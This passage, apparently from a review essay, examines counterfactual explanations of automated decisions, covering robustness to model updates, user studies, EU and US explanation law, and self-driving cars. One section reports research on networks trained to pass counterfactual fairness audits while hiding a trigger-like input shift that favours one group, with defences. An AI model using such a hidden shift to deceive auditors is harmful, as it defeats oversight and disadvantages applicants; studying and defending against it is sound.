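| RobX, strict setting | 100.0 | 1.367 |

The Wachter result is little better than chance, which is about what one would expect for a point right on the old boundary when the new boundary is equally likely to move either way. The most reliable methods roughly double the distance. The strict version of RobX requires over 40% more change than the balanced one, with no measurable gain on these data.

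In this comparison, APΔS gives advice that is both closer to the original input and more durable than the Wachter method's, but its guarantee covers only small changes to the weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from new starting weights. The small changes altered about 1% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with nearly 5% for retraining on resampled data. A lender therefore has to know how it will update its model before it can choose a method, and an applicant has no way of knowing which kind of update the lender will make.

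A high survival rate can also hide initial failures. On wine-quality data, 93% of the valid counterfactuals from the ROAR-LIME method survived. But only 73% of its counterfactuals had been valid for the original model, so overall about 68% of requests led to advice that worked.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a method meant to make the trade-off adjustable through one setting, the minimum average probability of approval across a group of models. The user can raise it for safer advice without retraining anything.

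All these methods put the burden of the lender's model changes on the applicant. Wachter and colleagues would rather put it on the lender. As Barocas and colleagues describe this proposal, the explanation would count as a promise, and the lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes, even if the model had since changed. This seems fairer when the model changes for reasons unrelated to the applicant, such as new starting weights. It is harder to defend when new data show that people like her rarely repay. An expiry date on the promise would limit the lender's risk and let the applicant know how long she has to make the changes.

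### A model trained to look fair

Auditors can use counterfactuals to look for discrimination. If rejected men and women need changes of about the same size to get approved, the lender appears to treat them alike. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks that could pass this check while favouring one group.

The researchers trained each network to predict accurately and to have counterfactuals that were, on average, about equally far from the true records of both groups. They also trained it so that a small, fixed change to the favoured group's records would lead the search to much closer counterfactuals. In their example, the change shifts a man's age by half a year. An auditor who starts the search from the true records sees equal treatment, but the lender can make the small change first and offer the favoured group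 easier terms. This is possible because the counterfactual a search finds can depend on where it starts.

One data set describes communities in the United States, and the network predicts whether a community has violent crime. The favoured group was communities without a black majority. With the Wachter method, the average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for majority-black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the small change, it was 1.8 for the favoured group, about a twentieth of the distance an auditor would have seen. The network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. With three other search methods the distance shrank by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, and on German credit data by a factor of about 2. The disguise was weaker with DiCE, because the averages on the communities data were 49.6 and 42.6 even before the change, which might have made an auditor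 suspicious.

The counterfactuals in the audit could all be valid and still mislead, because they were not the closest ones. The easier route was also available from the original records, but the search missed it. An exact solver would have found it, given enough time, and Slack and colleagues call for methods guaranteed to find the best answer.

They also tested simpler defences. Starting the Wachter search from a randomly shifted record cut the hidden advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, though the network trained against that search was only 75% accurate. Searching over fewer features made the manipulation less effective with little loss of accuracy. Smaller networks were also harder to manipulate, but their accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. The experiment assumed that the network's owner knew which search the auditor would use, and Slack and colleagues left open whether the manipulation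 would work against a different one. An auditor can take advantage of that assumption by using several methods and not announcing them. This secrecy need not conflict with the demand for disclosure above, which concerns the lender's own method.

### How much does one counterfactual explain?

White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that a counterfactual would be a shallow explanation even if the lender were honest, its model never changed and its search were perfect. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, a graduate who earns $32,000, and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. The system might ignore any rise in his income until it reaches $35,000, or it might accept $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA. The bank's statement is compatible with both, so Mr Jones does not learn how much his income matters or whether its effect depends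 on anything else.

Their standard comes from Woodward, who holds that an explanation needs both the facts of the case and a generalization relating the outcome to its causes. They add that no physicist would accept a list of instances and stop looking for the equation. Our applicant's counterfactual, an income of 52 with savings of 5, would also be true of a lender that ignored savings and required an income of 52. The formula would show her that savings count, and she could use it to work out the effect of any other change to her record.

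White and Garcez's method, CLEAR, supplies both. It fits an equation to the black box's behaviour around one case, finds actual counterfactuals by running the black box, and reports how far the equation's predictions are from the true results. The equation is only approximate, but it can be used to estimate the effects of many changes, whereas a counterfactual gives the exact result of one. In one test, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the record to "married" raised this to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61. Had the threshold been 0.6, this small error would have made the equation predict the wrong decision.

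According to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, the philosopher Sam Baron holds that any counterfactual can provide basic causal knowledge of a model, but that understanding why the model made its decision requires a complete causal picture. The first claim is plausible because a valid counterfactual describes a successful intervention, in which certain inputs changed, the others stayed the same, and the output changed. But the claim holds only if every change in the counterfactual is necessary.

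Complete causal information is much harder to provide, because the usual methods report only the smallest changes that would reverse a decision. Suppose either a slightly higher income or a different race would have reversed a loan refusal. If the distance measure treats the change of race as larger, the search returns only income, and a dishonest lender could choose the measure for that reason. Changing only the applicant's recorded race would expose this lender, but not one whose model uses race only in combination with another feature. A full check has to cover combinations of features, and 20 features have more than a million combinations, each with many possible values. Baron recommends giving people both practical advice and the complete causal information, but it is unclear whether anyone could compute all of that information for a large model.

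Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to identify the core reasons for a decision, just as an account of why a ripe apple falls should mention its weakened stem and the Earth's gravity but can leave out the Moon's pull. They concede that they have no method for identifying these reasons and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for it. Current measures of responsibility won't settle which reasons are core, because they can rank the same factors in opposite orders.

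A limited answer can be enough for a limited purpose. White and Garcez accept that a bank customer may need only a chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals, while a data scientist may want the equation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh do not object to practical advice, as long as the lender calls it a recommendation and also explains the decision. A single counterfactual supports the statement "You would have been approved with an income of 52," which the lender can verify by running its program once. It does not support "We refused you because of your income," which suggests that income was the main reason, or "your race played no part," which covers every combination in which race might have mattered.

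## Do these explanations help people understand and decide?

The lender correctly tells our applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 52. She may find this explanation helpful, but it may not enable her to predict how the lender would treat her brother, make a better decision about changing jobs, or form true beliefs about why some borrowers repay and others don't. An explanation can improve any one of these four outcomes without changing the others, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the rest. Researchers also rarely test the methods they propose on people. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method did so.

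### The alternatives people imagine

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) summarises research showing that when people imagine how things could have gone differently, they tend to undo events that were recent, exceptional or under someone's control. A program that looks for the smallest change does not favour such events unless a developer adds that preference. Developers often assume that counterfactuals are easy to understand because people produce them all the time, especially after something bad or unexpected, but a program's counterfactuals may differ from the ones people produce.

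People also pick different factors when they imagine how an event could have gone differently than when they name its causes. After reading a story about a crash, they say a drunk driver caused it, but that it wouldn't have happened if the main character had taken another way home.

According to one psychological theory, counterfactuals also require a listener to keep more in mind than causal explanations do. "If she had saved more, she would have got the loan" brings to mind both the imagined possibility and the real one, while "She was refused because she saved little" brings to mind only the real one. The counterfactual therefore carries more information but takes more effort. When people wrote diary entries about a fictional series of events, they produced twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones.

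People can also find a correct explanation less convincing when they know of another cause. Someone who knows that the sprinkler was on overnight will think it made the lawn wet, but tends to become less sure on hearing that it also rained. Psychologists call this discounting. One account is that people can now imagine the lawn being wet without the sprinkler, so the sprinkler seems less like the cause. The customer with the blocked card payment might dismiss the foreign location as a reason once she remembers the unusual amount, although either was enough to block the payment.

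Mentioning a background condition has a similar effect. Most people who know that lightning storms start forest fires conclude that there was a fire when they hear that there was a storm. Far fewer do so if someone has mentioned that a fire also needs dry leaves.

### Judged helpfulness and accurate prediction

Four experiments with 720 people in total compared counterfactual and causal wording. In the first, some participants tried an app that assessed whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, based on their weight, gender, units of alcohol, time spent drinking and whether they had eaten. Others tried an app that assessed whether chemicals were safe to handle, based on five technical measures such as pH and exposure duration. Both apps used the same cases and logic under different labels, so the main difference was how much people already knew about the subject.

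Each participant saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. One group read counterfactuals, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units. The other group read causal explanations, such as that she was under the limit because she drank few units. Everyone then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases. The cases were hard because they were all close to the limit.

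People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful than the causal explanations, but the group that read them predicted no better and was no more confident. In the second experiment, participants instead had to imagine that the new cases described themselves, and say whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. In the last two experiments, the app gave the opposite of its earlier decision every time, with matching explanations, so drinking less seemed to put people over the limit.

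| Task | People | App's decisions | Agreement with app: alcohol | Agreement with app: chemicals | Effect of counterfactual wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | 177 | correct | 66% | 56% | rated more helpful; same agreement |
| Decide for oneself | 173 | correct | 63% | 57% | no significant difference in rating; more agreement |
| Predict the app | 184 | reversed | 42% | 52% | none |
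| Decide for oneself | 186 | reversed | 43% | 53% | none |

Guessing would have given 50%. Counterfactuals had a small and uneven advantage in the second experiment, doing better on eight of the 16 cases and worse on six. They worked better when the app's answer was "safe", and causal explanations worked better when it was "unsafe". In both situations, the better explanation was the one that mentioned the danger, whether it would have happened or did happen. This suggests that mentioning the danger may matter more than whether the explanation is counterfactual or causal.

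The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the app, even when the app was wrong, which changes how to read the last two rows. People who agreed with a consistently wrong alcohol app 43% of the time were right 57% of the time. They knew enough about drinking to distrust the app, and they rated its explanations as much less helpful than those of the chemical app. But the same knowledge made them worse at predicting the app's decisions. After seeing 16 wrong decisions, they still expected the app to be right about alcohol. None of the four experiments had a group without explanations, so they can show which wording works better but not whether either one helps.

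The gap between ratings and predictions resembles what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate how well they understand zippers and helicopters, and they lower their ratings after trying to explain step by step how one works. A person who calls an explanation helpful may have the same mistaken feeling of understanding.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured the feeling and the understanding separately. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having it, and to choose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual with the help of a computer's advice. One group read if-then explanations, for example that the system would have advised a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30 degrees. A second group saw two similar past situations, one for each kind of advice, and a third saw only the advice. After 18 practice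 cases, everyone predicted the advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it.

The if-then group was best at naming the deciding factor, although people without explanations already got nearly 70% right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions. The if-then group also rated its own understanding more highly than the group without explanations did, but across participants these ratings did not correlate significantly with skill at naming the factor or making predictions. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, several participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held. White and Garcez would have expected the difficulty with new situations, because each explanation covers a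 single case.

Röber and colleagues used a larger sample and also found no improvement in prediction. They randomly assigned 236 people to four groups and asked them about Dutch house prices. In one part of the experiment, participants looked at 20 houses and guessed what price an AI model would predict for each. After each guess, they learned the true price and the model's prediction, and three of the groups also received an explanation of that prediction. None of these three groups guessed the model's predictions significantly better than the group without explanations.

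People don't consistently prefer counterfactual explanations. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who judged loans using counterfactual explanations reported understanding them less well than people given explanations based on individual features understood theirs. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed people six scenes in which an automated home or office did something unexpected. In one, the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room, and would have been at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector. Participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

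Participants had no overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They tended to prefer causal explanations in urgent scenes, and counterfactual ones when these suggested something they could do. They rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (an average of 4.24, compared with 2.94) but the content about the same. Part of the language gap may come from the template that produced the counterfactuals. For example, one said that the blinds would be fully down if the plant lights "were not off". The experiment had only 17 participants, all recruited through personal contacts, and did not test their understanding, so its results are best treated as ideas for a larger study.

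### Better decisions or just more trust

A second insulin experiment, with 45 new participants, tested people's decisions. This time the system's advice was right in only two thirds of the practice cases, and participants learned after each choice whether they had been correct, so they could work out when to ignore the system. In the test afterward, people given either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people given none, even when it was wrong. They did not make significantly more correct decisions.

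This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that explanations will help people catch a system's mistakes. The evidence is stronger for the past examples than for the if-then explanations, whose effect was only just statistically significant. That analysis also excluded one member of the if-then group, who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and van der Waa and colleagues report that the exclusion changed the results.

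In the house-price experiment, more trust may have been a good thing. One group saw each feature's importance score. Another saw an ordinary counterfactual, a single set of feature values for which the model would have predicted a price €50,000 lower. A third saw a range for each value, which might be a living area of 95 to 105 square metres instead of exactly 100.

Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while seeing the model's prediction. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. Later, they chose for each of 30 houses whether to rely on the model or on themselves. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, and the group with ranges chose the model more often. This difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers hid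 three of the ten facts about a house, because everyone then relied on the model most of the time.

In Röber and colleagues' experiment, ranges did significantly better than no explanation, while ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079). The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, so the results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the others. The model's accuracy also never varied, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stopped trusting a less accurate model, though the insulin experiment suggests that they might not.

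### Learning by trying and asking

The best results for counterfactuals come from an experiment with a computer game in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022). Players feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks depending on the mixture. After every second round, all players saw a summary of their choices, and half also saw what choices would have given better results. The hidden rule was that the second plant helped only if the aliens also got one or two leaves of the fourth and at least four of the fifth.

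The analysis covered 39 players. By the twelfth and last round, every pack in the group without counterfactuals was at the minimum size of two, while the other group's packs had been growing. Players who saw counterfactuals also correctly identified more of the plants that mattered, an average of three compared with 1.9. So they had learned at least part of the rule, even though they could have done well just by copying the counterfactuals, each of which was a better recipe.

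Kuhl and colleagues used the same game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group saw the closest better choice, and the other saw only choices that occurred in the model's training data, a common way of making counterfactuals plausible. Among the 74 players they analysed, those who saw the closest better choice had larger packs in the last two rounds, although the researchers had expected the plausible counterfactuals to teach more. The groups rated their explanations about equally, and neither was better at naming the plants that mattered.

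Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest choices were easier to learn from because they resembled what the player had just done. They also point out that novices don't know what is plausible in an alien's diet. A loan applicant, by contrast, knows that few people gain a degree without getting older, so this result is a poor reason to stop checking counterfactuals for plausibility. But it shows that a property researchers find desirable can make an explanation less useful to a particular audience.

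The game lets people act on an explanation and see the result, which the insulin experiments allowed only to a limited extent. Another way to involve people is to let them ask questions. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) first showed 17 people videos of real driving, including crashes and near-crashes, and told them the car was driving itself. The participants asked more than 300 questions, which a researcher posing as the car answered. They asked partly to find out what had happened and partly to dispute what the car had done.

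In a second study, 83 people watched the videos. Some also read a written explanation, some could ask questions, and some had both. The group with both understood the car's decisions better than the group that only watched the videos and the group that could ask questions but had no written explanation. People may need some explanation before they know what to ask. The result supports giving our applicant an interactive tool as well as a written explanation, although the explanations in the study were not specifically counterfactual.

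### Taking correlations for causes

A person can learn exactly how a model behaves and still come away with a false belief about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this by asking 93 people about nine factors in a story about Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. The factors included a degree, which could raise his salary, an office plant, which surely wouldn't, and renting a penthouse, which is more likely to be a result of high pay than a cause.

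One group only answered questions about the factors. A second group was also told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group was told this too, and was given a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants rated from 0 to 100 to what extent they expected people with each factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a raise.

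The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend the changes, but did not significantly raise their expectations that employees with these factors earn more, compared with the group that knew only the prediction. So the participants had begun to treat the factors as ways to raise a salary, rather than simply seeing them as better predictors of it. The effect was small overall and did not appear for the degree or the choice between public and private employment, changes people already recommended without any explanation.

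In a second experiment, with 271 people, half also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were about these correlations too. The counterfactuals again made people more willing to recommend the changes if they hadn't read the note. Those who saw the counterfactuals and read the note were about as willing as people who had seen only the prediction.

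Another experiment may help explain why such a simple warning works. A man in an elevator spread his hands each time the doors began to close, and a hidden accomplice pressed a button to reopen them. Most passengers later gave explanations in which the man had opened the doors. When the experimenters asked what they had ultimately concluded, the passengers were less sure of this than they had briefly been in the elevator. People seem to infer causes quickly from events that happen together, and to correct themselves, at least partly, when they have a reason to think again.

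Tešić and Hahn reminded participants of the note before they answered the questions, so a line at the bottom of a refusal letter might have much less effect. A lender could still add one at almost no cost, telling our applicant that savings raise her score but that it doesn't know whether saving more would make her better able to repay.

### Experts under time pressure

Most people in these experiments were laypeople doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment, and nobody had to live with the consequences. Each experiment took no more than about an hour, so none followed anyone acting on a counterfactual over a period as long as a year. Apart from doctors' reviews of medical images, the experiments provide little evidence about how professionals use such explanations in their own work.

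The alcohol experiments suggest that people who know a subject will notice absurd explanations, but may also assume that the system reasons as they do. Technical training doesn't guarantee careful use of explanations either. When data scientists examined a model of people's incomes with tools that visualised its behaviour, the tools seemed to encourage quick, superficial judgements about whether the model was good.

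The other large gap is time pressure. Participants in the insulin experiments could study each explanation for as long as they liked, and the alien game kept players on the feedback page for at least ten seconds. An operator deciding whether to override a machine may have less time than that to read the explanation and act. If counterfactuals take more effort because they involve two possibilities, a deadline should reduce their usefulness more than that of causal explanations. Participants preferred causal explanations in the urgent smart-home scenes, which fits this prediction, but they were looking at slides and had no deadline themselves. A proper test would give experienced operators both kinds of explanation under a real time limit, include some wrong decisions by the system, and count how many of those the operators caught.

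## Does the law require such explanations?

No major law in the European Union or the United States requires counterfactual explanations by name. Several laws require a company to explain a refusal in some form, and the EU's highest court has suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy one of them.

In a 2017 paper, Wachter and colleagues concluded that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018, offered little support for any of their three aims for explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better one in future. The word "explanation" appears only once in the GDPR, in a preamble that isn't binding. Wachter and colleagues read the binding articles as requiring a company to give only a general overview of its data processing, much like a privacy notice, and not an explanation of any particular decision. They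 also found no explicit link between the right to contest a decision and any right to have it explained, and nothing about advice on future decisions.

They therefore recommended that companies go beyond what the law required and provide counterfactuals on request, for approvals as well as refusals, and even if a person had been involved in the decision. Because models change, a company would have to compute the counterfactuals at the time of the decision or keep a copy of the model.

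### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) contradicts part of this reading. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that any further information was a trade secret.

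In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the firm. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had given CK no further information. CK then asked a Vienna court to enforce the ruling, and the court appointed an expert. The expert thought that the firm should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The court had good reason to want a check, because the score the firm had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

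The Vienna court asked what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation satisfies this duty. The firm also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had given CK.

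The Court added that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court doesn't use the word. The Court leaves the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation is enough, and does not require companies to provide one.

A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision just by calling the information a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

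### The three aims after the judgment

Suppose the lender in our example writes to the applicant, "You would have got the loan with an income of 52." This is concise and plain, but it doesn't tell her that the lender also used her savings, so it probably falls short of the Court's requirement that she can understand which of her data the lender used. The lender could easily fix this by listing the data it used and adding a second variation, such as savings of 8.

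The Court also held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, a link that Wachter and colleagues could not find in the text. They had argued that counterfactuals would be useful for this anyway, especially when a decision rests on mistaken data. People have a right to correct errors in their records, but a company may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and a counterfactual can direct her to one that affected the decision.

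The letter can also lead the applicant to check the wrong figure. Suppose she has savings of 8, but the lender has recorded 5 by mistake. Her true total is 72, so the lender should have approved the loan. If the letter mentions only an income of 52, she will check her income, find that the lender recorded it correctly, and perhaps give up. A letter that mentioned savings of 8 would have exposed the mistake immediately. She would also be wise to request a copy of her data, which the Court treats as a separate right.

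The value of an explanation also depends on how the challenge is handled. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a loan officer ignores the system and decides the case afresh, an explanation of the system's decision has little effect on the outcome. The new decision is no longer fully automated, so if the officer also refuses the applicant, she loses the GDPR's safeguards against automated decisions.

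The judgment does not help people with the third aim, getting a better decision in future. EU data protection authorities have suggested in guidelines that tips on lowering an insurance premium could be useful, but the GDPR does not require companies to give advice that people can follow. A lender also does not have to find out how a higher income would affect an applicant's savings before it mentions income.

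### Decisions that people and machines share

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice extended this to a credit agency's score if the lender relies heavily on it. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a commentary on these rights, describes a newer consumer credit rule with a lower threshold. Since 20 November 2026, people have been able to ask a lender to explain clearly any credit assessment that involved automated processing of their data, and to have a person review the assessment.

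Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that people make with the help of a system. People can request an explanation if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one for recruitment, credit assessment, or pricing life and health insurance. The list does not include fraud detection, so the customer with the blocked card payment could not request an explanation under Article 86. The article also excludes the systems listed for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

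The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if it bought the system from someone else. A counterfactual is convenient because the organisation only has to be able to run the system to find one. But the person affected can ask about the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, and a counterfactual for the system's output may cover neither. For example, if a loan officer refuses some people whose total is just above 72, "you would have been approved with an income of 52" may be false even though the system would have recommended approval at that income.

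The date from which Article 86 applies is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the EU adopted them in June 2026 and published them on 24 July. For the systems in Annex III, the amending regulation postpones the first three sections of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027, but it leaves the Act's general starting date unchanged. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, therefore warns against assuming that everything has been postponed.

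Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has apparently applied since August. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Until someone settles this, she would do better to rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit rules.

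### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses an application to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty long predates proposals to use counterfactuals for the purpose, and it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

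The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose people who only just qualified have an average income of 44 and average savings of 7. Our applicant is 4 points behind them on income and 8 points behind on savings, because each unit of savings is worth four points, so the main reason is savings. If all applicants average 60 for income and 6 for savings, she is 20 points behind on income and 4 on savings, so the main reason becomes income, and either reason complies with the rule.

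The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A counterfactual would be more useful to someone who wants to know how far she fell short. But a principal reason has to be a factor that actually lowered her standing, whereas a counterfactual can mention any change that would have led to approval.

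Colorado's new law covers more kinds of decision. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, such as one about a job. It replaces a broad AI law that the state passed in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

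According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, Colorado requires that a person who gets an unfavourable decision receive a plain description of the decision and the technology's role, along with a simple way to ask for more information. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) gives a 30-day deadline for the explanation and a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation. People can also correct their data and ask for human review, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says the organisation must provide a review only if commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a person who gets no explanation cannot sue under it.

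| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fully automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to her data | 2018 |
| EU consumer credit rules | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation and human review | 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 |
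| US credit law | Refusals of credit | The principal reasons | 1970s |
| Colorado | Materially influenced by automated technology | The technology's role, more information on request, correction and sometimes review | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |

The attorney general must still adopt rules on what Colorado's disclosures have to contain. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises graduate student Kerry Thornhill's comment on the October 2026 draft. She objects to notices that name only a category of data. A rejected job applicant can do little if told only that the employer considered "employment information". If she learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement, or how the employer applied it. A counterfactual such as "You would have qualified with twelve months' experience" would convey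 most of this, as long as it also stated the recorded figure. Thornhill also wants employers to distinguish what produced the system's output from their own reasons for acting on it.

### Explained but possibly wrong

Counterfactuals have clear advantages for companies that must explain decisions. They are short, need not contain anyone else's data, and reveal little about the model if the company doesn't give out too many. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals answered the two main objections to a legal right to explanation, that complex systems are too hard to explain and that explanations would expose trade secrets. An authority can also check a counterfactual by running the system on the changed record. This would have been useful in CK's dispute if the authority ran the version of the system that had assessed her.

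A correct explanation does not show that the decision was correct. Suppose two people each have an income of 40 and savings of 5. The lender refuses both and gives them the same counterfactual. One would have repaid the loan and the other would have defaulted, so only the first refusal was a mistake. Any explanation computed only from the model and the applicant's record would be the same for both people, so it cannot show which refusal was wrong. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about the most popular explanation methods. The lender's full formula has the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer another description of the model to a counterfactual.

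Counterfactuals are also weak evidence of whether a decision was lawful. If a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her with a different postcode, she learns that her postcode mattered. To judge whether this is unlawful discrimination, she would also need to know how the lender's use of postcodes affects different groups and whether the lender can justify it, which she can't learn from her own case alone.

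SmarterArticles describes two other critical papers from 2026. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails. SmarterArticles itself concludes that an explanation can be correct and legally defensible but almost useless to the person who receives it.

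"Fiction" seems too strong for counterfactuals, because a well-chosen one can expose wrong records and misapplied requirements, which are ordinary errors. The word is fairer when the explanation is all that a person gets. To argue that the lender's threshold is wrong, our applicant would need to know how often people with totals near 60 repay their loans, and none of these laws clearly entitles her to that information. The list of scores that the expert in Vienna wanted for CK would have helped CK check whether the firm applied its rule consistently, but not whether the rule predicted who would pay.

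## How are the decisions of cars and robots explained?

A self-driving car makes a series of decisions, each affecting what comes next, whereas a lender's system decides once, using a record that stays the same. If the car moves into the left lane, its sensors soon pick up different cars, whose drivers may brake or close the gap. To find out what would have happened if it had stayed in its lane, we have to work out the rest of the journey, including what everyone else would have done, and some of that depends on chance.

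In early work, researchers wrote down the causal structure in advance. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, extended the structural causal model to include the actions of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In the graph, as *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, every arrow is labelled with an action, and each variable has a separate equation for each action that can affect it. To answer "Why not action B?", the method uses the equations to calculate the results of both B and the action the agent took, then reports where they differ. In a study with 120 people who watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, these explanations helped people predict what the agent would do and left them more satisfied. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement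 Learning* (2020), the explanations did not significantly increase trust.

A fixed graph can work for a game with a known list of quantities. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that it works badly for traffic, because nobody can list every factor, the graph soon becomes too large to use, and somebody would have to rebuild it as the situation on the road changes.

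### Rewinding the scene

Their method, CEMA, replaces the graph with a program that can simulate how a scene might continue, with more likely continuations coming up more often. In their main example, another car cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down to turn right at a junction. The self-driving car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA then does the following:

1. It rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change.
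2. It simulates 100 possible futures from there. The car in front turns right in some and drives straight on in others, and the self-driving car responds each time, sometimes by changing lanes.
3. It compares the futures that contain the lane change with those that don't.

The comparison produces two kinds of answer, one of which gives the purpose of the action. For each factor the car's planner uses, such as journey time, comfort and collisions, CEMA subtracts the average in the futures without the lane change from the average in the futures with it. Here the largest difference was in journey time, so the answer is that changing lanes gets the passenger there sooner.

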